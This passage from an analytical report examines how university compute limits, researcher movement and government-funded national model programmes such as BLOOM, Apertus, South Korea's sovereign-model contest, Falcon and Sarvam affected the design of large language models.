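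The Tsinghua group's habit of adapting its software to several kinds of chips has lasted longer. The group was already doing this in March 2022, half a year before the first US controls on AI chips, because it could not get enough computing power any other way. Zhipu has since adapted GLM-5 to seven families of Chinese chips. Export controls have given the company a stronger reason to do this, so it is unclear how much of it is habit.

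ModelBest came from another Tsinghua laboratory, the natural language processing group. During the GLM-130B project, members of that group worked on software to run the model on a server with cheaper graphics cards. Two of them, Zhiyuan Liu and Guoyang Zeng, later co-founded ModelBest, whose MiniCPM models are small enough for phones and laptops. The group's interest in modest hardware seems to have carried over to the company, although there is also a market for such models.

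Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, had a more international training. Yang graduated from Tsinghua in 2015, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, then returned to China and founded Moonshot in 2023. Yang is one of the ten returnees in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample. At Carnegie Mellon, Yang co-wrote the paper on Transformer-XL, a method that lets a model use stored information from earlier parts of a long text. Yang also contributed to the original GLM method and to FastMoE, 2021 software from Tsinghua for training mixture-of-experts models.

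Moonshot's models reflect both interests, since they are very sparse mixtures of experts and Yang, the company's founder, names handling long texts as a main aim. But Moonshot's Kimi K2 has nearly the same structure as DeepSeek-V3, even though Yang trained at a leading American university and DeepSeek's founder described its team as all local. Yang's university training seems to have influenced which problems he wanted to solve more than the structure of the model Moonshot built.

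Tsinghua's earlier work also bears on whether chip shortages led Chinese developers to mixtures of experts. In 2021 the Knowledge Engineering Group helped build WuDao, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters and 480 experts, by extending a dense model with 4.8 billion parameters. Researchers in Beijing therefore had experience with very large mixtures of experts before the export controls. But the group wrote in 2022 that such models performed worse than dense models of the same scale, and it made GLM-130B dense.

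### How little computing power universities have

A university group could hardly build an equivalent of GLM-130B at today's frontier. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Training DeepSeek-V3 on four H800s would take about 80 years. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) cites another survey in which only 10% of scientists had access to state-of-the-art hardware.

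In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), Chen, Bao and colleagues identified the GPUs mentioned in 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. Among the 2025 papers that gave enough detail, the median hardware could perform 1,248 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the same as four A100 GPUs. Papers with authors from industry tended to report more computing power.

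In the early 2010s, academic laboratories built about 65% of the models that used the most computation, but by 2022 teams made up entirely of company researchers built 81%, according to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024). The gap between universities and companies may have been narrower in China, because Chinese research organisations built a notable fraction of the large models that still came from outside industry. One possible reason is that companies lent chips to universities, as a company closely tied to Tsinghua University did for GLM-130B.

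The gap probably affects which topics academics choose. Chen and colleagues found the most hardware in papers on AI agents, programming models and language modelling, and less in papers on grammar or sentiment. This may be because researchers with few GPUs avoid the first group of topics, or simply because those topics need more GPUs. Allen and Taufer add that academics need grants for promotion and may therefore study what funders will pay for, which they present as a concern for the field to investigate. Competition for grants has increased, with the US National Science Foundation approving 19% of applications in the 2025 financial year, down from 26%.

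Other studies find a weaker effect. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 6,517 papers, surveyed 229 first authors, and found no strong link between computing resources and whether researchers worked in universities or companies. In an earlier survey by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, more researchers named talent than computing power as the limit on their choice of projects.

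Studies of published papers can easily miss the effect of hardware access on model design. Academics who abandon an experiment for lack of GPUs don't publish a paper on it, and companies rarely publish details of their largest training runs. A survey asking researchers what they would have tried with a hundred times as many chips would be more informative.

Chen and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in reported hardware capacity goes with a rise of only 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking. Academics can therefore still do influential work with a few GPUs, which agrees with Barnett's finding that many innovations needed little computation. But testing an idea at full scale usually requires a company's cluster, so companies mostly decide which university proposals reach a frontier model.

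### What spreads through papers and what moves with people

In the 2024 interview, Liang said that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing and that he expected rivals to catch up even if it kept its work secret. He saw the company's lasting advantage in its team, whose members "accumulate know-how" as they work. Competitors have since adopted DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) without that team. Raschka notes that MLA is harder to implement and serve than the usual method of sharing keys and values between heads, but developers in China and France have done both.

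Some know-how is hard to copy, including which experiments failed, how to clean the data and how to recognise that a training run is about to collapse. Researchers can write some of this down, as Zeng and colleagues did when they published their training logs and many of their failed attempts. They found that a sudden jump in the size of the adjustments to the model usually came a few steps before a collapse. Companies have less reason to publish such details, so a competitor may have to hire someone who knows them.

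DeepSeek's V4 report names nearly 300 researchers and engineers and marks ten of them as having left, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures* (2026). At least five core researchers have left since the second half of 2025, including people who worked on base models and reasoning. Some of the 31 people named on all seven papers may therefore have left the company.

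The effect of these departures would be hard to see in another company's architecture, because DeepSeek had already published its main ideas. A former employee's knowledge would more likely lead to fewer failed runs or less computation wasted on experiments, and companies seldom disclose either.

The movement of researchers matters more for spreading designs that companies keep secret, as the leading US companies do, because hiring their researchers could be one of the few ways for a rival to learn about them. Sheehan and Zhuang's figures suggest that few established Chinese researchers took that knowledge home between 2019 and 2025. But of the ten who returned, two founded start-ups and two took leading roles at large technology companies, where one person's experience can influence a whole model.

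## Public money and national model programmes

University groups rarely have enough GPUs to train a large model, but a government can lend them a supercomputer. It can also pay companies to build what officials call a sovereign model, which the country can run and change without a foreign company's permission. In return, the government can decide which languages the model must handle, how much the developers must publish, and which copyright and privacy rules the training data must meet. It can require developers to train the model from scratch, starting with random parameters instead of someone else's. The computing time it grants limits the model's size, and the computer it offers determines which chips the developers use.

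These conditions do not specify the architecture in the narrow sense (the attention method, the arrangement of layers and experts, and the functions applied between matrix multiplications), but they can affect it indirectly. For example, a tokenizer built mainly from English text splits Hindi words into many pieces, which makes Hindi slower and more expensive to process. Adding Hindi tokens solves this but enlarges the table that converts tokens into vectors.

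### BLOOM and the Jean Zay computer

BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model released in 2022, began with a grant of time on Jean Zay, a state-funded French supercomputer. The public agency GENCI awarded the grant to a project started by Hugging Face and French language researchers (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022, *BLOOM*). The project soon opened to outsiders, and more than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered. The largest group came from the United States.

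The size of the grant determined the size of the model. Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, explain the calculation. They had 52 servers with eight A100s each for 18 weeks and kept four servers in reserve, which left 384 GPUs:

384 GPUs × 18 weeks × 168 hours = 1,161,216 GPU-hours

The grant came to about 3.9 × 10²³ operations at the speed BLOOM's designers expected, with an allowance for downtime. Their formula for an English-only model gave 392 billion parameters and 165 billion tokens for that amount of computation. They rejected this split because it would have left too little text for the rarer of BLOOM's 46 languages. They set a target of 300 to 400 billion tokens, which left enough computation for 160 to 200 billion parameters, roughly half the number from the formula.

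DeepMind published a better formula while the project was under way. Under that formula, the same computation would have gone into a model with 50 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. The group doubted it could have trained such a model, because it did not have that much good text in so many languages.

The group timed 20 versions of the model to choose its shape. It chose 70 layers because that version ran 3% faster than an 82-layer version of nearly the same size, although a theoretical estimate put the best number at about 80. Any developer with ordinary A100 servers would probably have measured something similar, so France had little influence on this choice.

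Jean Zay's older chips may have affected the model's architecture. The group ran early tests of a 104-billion-parameter model on Nvidia V100s, which lack the BF16 number format, and training in FP16 kept collapsing. Adding a normalisation step just after tokens are converted into vectors made training much more stable, but in a comparison of 1.3-billion-parameter models it lowered the average test score from 43.5% to 42.2%. The group later got A100s and trained the final model in BF16, which by itself may have prevented the collapses, but kept the extra step as a precaution. If the group had had A100s from the start, it might never have added the step. Public ownership of the computer made no difference, though, because a company with only V100s would have faced the same problem.

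BLOOM's many languages had a larger effect on its design. Its vocabulary has 250,880 entries, including 200 spare ones, about five times as many as GPT-2's. The group chose a total divisible by 128 and by 4, to suit the GPUs and the parallel layout. At BLOOM's width of 14,336, the table of token vectors takes 3.6 billion parameters. With this vocabulary, the tokenizer needs only 9% more tokens for Hindi than one built for Hindi alone, and 11% fewer for French than a French one. But in small-scale tests, covering many languages made a model worse at English. The multilingual model averaged 38.6% on English tasks, compared with 41.7% for an English-only model and 33.3% for guessing.

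The developers did not consider a mixture of experts, because they knew of no widely used software for training one on GPUs at that scale, a problem that more GPU-hours would not have solved.

### Apertus and the Alps computer

Switzerland gave its researchers a much larger computer, Alps, which has 10,752 of Nvidia's GH200 chips. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre used up to 4,096 of these chips at once to train Apertus, released in September 2025. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) reports that training the largest version took about three months and over 6 million GPU-hours, more than five times BLOOM's grant and on newer chips.

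Apertus differs from other models mainly in its data. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes training on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the text in languages other than English. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell AI companies not to collect their pages. The Apertus team obeyed the requests in place in January 2025 and also removed those sites from data collected before their owners had objected. It did so to comply with the data provisions of the European Union's AI Act, although Switzerland is not an EU member.

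Concern about copying also affected the training method. Models normally learn to predict every token of a text. Apertus uses a variant called the Goldfish objective, which leaves some tokens out of the training error so that the model does not learn any passage in full. The developers found that the model did not reproduce passages word for word even after training on them 128 times.

The larger Apertus model's architecture is close to that of Meta's Llama 3 70B. Both have 80 layers, a width of 8,192, and 64 attention heads that share eight sets of keys and values. The main structural difference is in the feed-forward networks, where Apertus uses xIELU, an activation function that one of the project's leaders had helped to develop. These networks have two matrices per layer and 43,008 hidden units in Apertus, compared with three matrices and 28,672 hidden units in Llama, so they have the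 same number of parameters in both models (2 × 43,008 = 3 × 28,672).

In experiments with models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, the team's changes to the architecture and training method together improved efficiency by 30 to 40%. Public support helped get xIELU, an unusual component, into a large model, because staff at the supercomputing centre wrote a special routine to make it work at scale. No law or funding condition required its use.

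The computer affected the parallel layout. Each Alps server has four GPUs, and the team split every matrix across four. Meta's servers had eight GPUs, and it split Llama 3's matrices across eight.

Computing time alone does not explain why Apertus fell short of the leading models. Training its 70-billion-parameter version took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek used a mixture of experts, which let it train a far larger model with less computation. It also had a more specialised team and, unlike Apertus, did not try to cover 1,800 languages.

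### South Korea's rule against borrowed parameters

South Korea's science ministry held a contest and in August 2025 chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, promising them GPUs and other help. Asia Business Daily's *Five Leading Consortiums, Including Naver and LG, Selected* puts the initial budget at 200 billion won, or about $150 million. The teams had proposed licences that would let other companies use their models commercially, according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025).

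The contest's best-known condition was that teams train their models from scratch. Under the ministry's definition, as reported in The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026), developers should create the architecture, data and training process themselves, though they may use open-source tools. Foreign licences must not restrict the model's use. Taken literally, the architecture requirement would exclude almost every team, since all of them built on published work from abroad. In practice, the January 2026 decision depended on the parameters. Naver Cloud had used an image encoder from Alibaba's Qwen with its trained parameters. The licence allowed this, but the ministry required newly initialised parameters and eliminated the company.

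Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project* reports that some people compared borrowing an encoder to borrowing eyes or ears, but critics replied that trained parameters also contain the results of another developer's data and computation.

A rule that models must be built from scratch lets developers choose a new architecture, which they mostly couldn't do if they started from an existing model, but it doesn't give them a reason to. The first-round models from LG, SK Telecom and Upstage were all mixtures of experts, and SK Telecom's used DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA).

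Language again affected the design more directly. Digital Today reports that NC AI reserved 20% of its tokenizer's vocabulary for Korean and added a way to compose Korean letters so the model could handle archaic spellings.

The contest's scoring did not favour the most capable model either. Motif Technologies, a start-up that joined after Naver Cloud and NC AI left, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from several tests. Upstage scored 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31 (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). But the index counted for only 25 of the 100 points (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*). Another 15 points came from a Korean agency's tests, and 60 from experts and users. In August the ministry eliminated Motif, mainly because it rated the company's model lower for usability and practical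 application.

A developer trying to survive such a contest has reason to make a reliable product and sign up customers. An unusual attention method would help only if it improved the results. Motif had developed one in 2025 for a much smaller model, before it joined the contest.

Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reports that the ministry was raising its support for the three remaining teams from about 768 Nvidia B200s to about 1,000 for the second half of 2026, which it valued at 40 billion won per team. Each team probably gets its own 1,000 chips, because that works out to about $7 per chip-hour, while sharing them among all three teams would imply an implausibly high price of about $20.

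At 40% of peak speed, 1,000 B200s could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations in six months if the team ran no other experiments. That is about four times what DeepSeek-V3 needed, but little more than a third of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024.

### How the programmes compare

The table compares these programmes with four others. The last column gives an estimate of training compute, calculated from each model's published size and number of training tokens, assuming six operations per active parameter per token. In the same units, DeepSeek-V3 used 3.3 and the largest Llama 3 model used 38.

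| Country | Public support | Chips | Main aims or conditions | Example of a resulting model | Training operations (× 10²⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1.16 million GPU-hours | Nvidia A100 | 46 languages, open parameters | BLOOM, 176 billion, dense | 0.4 |
| Switzerland | Over 6 million GPU-hours | Nvidia GH200 | Open data, respect for opt-outs, 1,811 languages | Apertus, 70 billion, dense | 6.3 |
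| South Korea | GPUs worth 40 billion won per team for six months | Nvidia B200 | New parameters, Korean control | Solar Open, 100 billion, mixture of experts | 1.4 |
| India | Subsidised use of 4,096 GPUs | Nvidia H100 | Indian languages, training from scratch | Sarvam 105B, mixture of experts | 0.7 |
| Japan | Subsidised cloud computing | Mostly Nvidia | Strong Japanese, shared findings | PLaMo-100B, dense | 1.2 |
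| European Union | Time on shared supercomputers | AMD and Nvidia | European languages, openness, EU law | TildeOpen, 30 billion, dense | 0.4 |
| United Arab Emirates | State-funded institutes | Rented Nvidia A100s for Falcon | Open parameters | Falcon 180B, dense | 3.8 |

The forms of support are hard to compare in money terms. India's government approved about $1.25 billion for its IndiaAI Mission in 2024, but this also pays for data, training courses and start-ups. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European organisations that began work in 2025, has a budget of €37.4 million, which excludes its computing time on the EU's supercomputers. The operation counts in the last column are a better guide to how much computation went into each model, though they leave out failed experiments and post-training.

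India's programme shows that requiring a model to be trained from scratch does little to determine its structure. The government chose the start-up Sarvam in April 2025 to build a sovereign model. The following month Sarvam released a model that it had made by further training one from the French company Mistral, which critics thought a poor start for a national effort. In early 2026 it released two models trained from scratch, with 30 and 105 billion parameters. Both are mixtures of experts, and the larger one uses MLA, an attention method developed by a Chinese company. Indian engineers controlled the training of these models from the beginning, but the structure still came from abroad.

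Japan's public supercomputer Fugaku has no GPUs and runs on processors that Fujitsu designed for scientific work. In 2024 a group of Japanese universities and companies used nearly 14,000 of these processors to train Fugaku-LLM, which has 13 billion parameters. They had to rewrite much of the software, especially for multiplying matrices and exchanging data, and the hardware probably limited the model's size. The model is still an ordinary dense transformer in the style of GPT, even though Fugaku differs from an Nvidia cluster far more than an H800 does from an H100.

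The Latvian company Tilde trained TildeOpen on LUMI, an EU supercomputer in Finland that has AMD chips. This model is also a dense transformer, and its design shows no obvious influence from the hardware. Tilde put its main effort into the tokenizer, which it designed so that the same content takes a similar number of tokens in each of 34 languages.

### Falcon, K2 and the Cerebras chips

The United Arab Emirates has come closest to a distinctive architecture. The Technology Innovation Institute, funded by the Abu Dhabi government, released Falcon 40B in 2023 and Falcon 180B a few months later. Each was for a time among the best open-weight models. The institute trained them on rented Amazon servers with fairly slow connections. It split each layer across eight GPUs and gave each GPU one set of keys and values, shared by the attention heads on that GPU, so that no GPU needed a copy of another's.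 The way the institute split the model therefore determined a detail of the attention method. But Google researchers published much the same method in 2023, and many companies use it, so it is not specific to the Emirates or to public funding.

The institute's Falcon-H1 models, from 2025, depart further from the standard transformer. In every layer, ordinary attention runs in parallel with Mamba, which keeps a running summary of the text, as linear attention does. The largest version has 34 billion parameters, far fewer than Falcon 180B. Nvidia had already tried a similar arrangement in a small model in 2024, so state money was not needed to come up with the idea, but a state-funded institute developed it into a family of models.

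The Emirates also had access to chips that could have encouraged a different design. The US company Cerebras makes a processor from an entire silicon wafer, which can compute a whole layer without dividing its matrices among devices. The parameters stream in from a separate memory. In 2023 the Abu Dhabi company G42 used these machines to train Jais, a model for Arabic and English, with Cerebras and the state-funded Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The developers could have tried layer shapes that run badly on GPU clusters, but they chose a structure like GPT-3's, with BLOOM's method of recording word positions and a different feed-forward function that was already common. The decision to cover Arabic had a more visible effect on the model, in its vocabulary and mix of training text.

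The same university's K2 models (unrelated to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2) are not designed around Cerebras hardware either. K2 Think, released in September 2025, runs on Cerebras machines at about 2,000 tokens per second, but its developers built it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which was developed independently of those machines. The university then trained its own dense 70-billion-parameter model, K2-V2, and based the next K2 Think on it. This made K2 Think more independent, but its structure did not become much more unusual.

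### The United States and China

In the United States, private companies pay for frontier models, and public money mostly supports academic research and open models. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised $152 million, roughly half each, to the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its OLMo models with their training data and code. Four American technology companies planned to spend about 2,000 times as much on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. OLMo is influential mainly because it is open. The Apertus team, for instance, tested its training method by repeating part of OLMo 2's training.

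The Chinese government has also supported model development through state-backed laboratories that train models themselves. In 2021 Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and Huawei trained PanGu-α on 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend 910 chips. This was over a year before the first US controls on AI chips for China, although the United States had already restricted sales to Huawei. In their design study for BLOOM, Le Scao and colleagues list PanGu-α with 207 billion parameters, 64 layers and a width of 16,384, the same width as DeepMind's Gopher. It was trained on only 42 billion tokens, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3. The early use of domestic chips at a state laboratory thus produced a large, undertrained dense model rather than a new architecture.

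Chinese state laboratories can also build on private companies' models. Shanghai AI Laboratory built its scientific model Intern-S1, released in 2025, on Alibaba's Qwen3. Because Alibaba is Chinese, the laboratory could avoid the cost of pretraining without depending on a foreign developer. A comparable model would have been ineligible under South Korea's contest rules, but South Korea takes the same approach elsewhere. For a government cybersecurity project, Naver Cloud will build models on its own HyperCLOVA X and LG's EXAONE, according to 김 (2026), in *네이버클라우드, 정부 보안 특화 AI 사업자 선정…공격·방어 '투트랙' 개발*.

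Chinese subsidies are more likely to influence design through the choice of chips. Several cities give companies vouchers for computing time. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that some local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use domestic chips, and Reuters reported that the central government had told state-funded data centres to stop using foreign AI chips. These measures could push a developer towards Huawei's Ascend chips even when it can get better ones. State-owned China Telecom, for example, gave its Xing 4 model fewer, wider layers partly to suit Ascend. This links government policy to model structure more closely than anything in the French, Swiss or Korean programmes, although the same shape might also have been faster on Nvidia's chips.

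### Results in 2026 and the case for national models

No national programme had produced a frontier model by early December 2026. Motif 3 came closest. The South Korean science ministry said in August that the model ranked tenth in the world on the Artificial Analysis index and first among models from outside the United States and China. This was a strong result for a small company with about half a year of public support. But a single index is limited evidence, and developers can tune models to known tests, though Artificial Analysis told the ministry it had found no sign of systematic memorisation or overfitting.

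The South Korean government no longer relies on the contest to produce frontier models. It originally wanted models with at least 95% of the performance of the world's best. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, reports that officials now admit competition at the frontier has changed, particularly since Anthropic's Claude Mythos showed how fast the leading models were improving. The government plans to start a separate 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) frontier programme in March 2027. Its budget is more than 20 times the contest's initial budget, but about 1% of what the four American companies planned to spend in 2025.

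Some critics think the plan was wrong from the start. In *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, Nam (2026) reports that Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, pointed out that American and Chinese models were already advancing when the government set its target. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University argues that once a Korean frontier model exists, companies and public bodies will probably use it instead of the contest's winners. Lee therefore questions whether the contest needs to continue and suggests that concentrating resources on the frontier programme could be more effective.

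The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, replies that industry does not always need a huge frontier model and must also consider cost, speed, security and specialisation. This is a reasonable argument for having smaller models, but a weaker one for training them from scratch, because a company can adapt an open-weight Chinese or American model more cheaply. The government would also need to show that Korean users benefit from control over the whole process, for example because they can't accept unknown training data or fear that a foreign licence might change. The contest has also trained more engineers, a benefit that doesn't depend on the winning model staying competitive.

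Apertus is easier to judge by its own aims, because its developers never promised to match the best commercial models. Ibrahim (2026), in *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports over four million downloads and some practical uses after a year, but also weaknesses on key tasks that limit its competitiveness. Version 1.5 added images and audio in July 2026, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Apertus 1.5*. Few companies would see much profit in supporting Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language, which has about 60,000 speakers. Apertus has become much better at it, according to *Lia Rumantscha*, an October 2026 article on the Swiss media site persoenlich.com. The umbrella organisation for Romansh speakers says its translation system contributed to the improvement.

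Rankings also do not measure the value of openness. Outsiders can check which texts Apertus was trained on, test whether it has memorised them and repeat parts of the training. They can do none of this with a closed model, and only some of it with an open-weight model whose developer keeps the data secret. Download counts do not show how many people use this openness. A count of published audits, or of public bodies that chose Apertus because of its data, would be better evidence.

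As of 26 November 2026, the agency that runs South Korea's contest was revising its evaluation method before the final round and preparing to finance the frontier programme through a government fund, according to 이 (2026), in *박윤규 NIPA 원장 "독파모 평가 지적사항 해소 방안 논의 중"*. The ministry expects to choose the two finalists in February, a month before the frontier programme begins.
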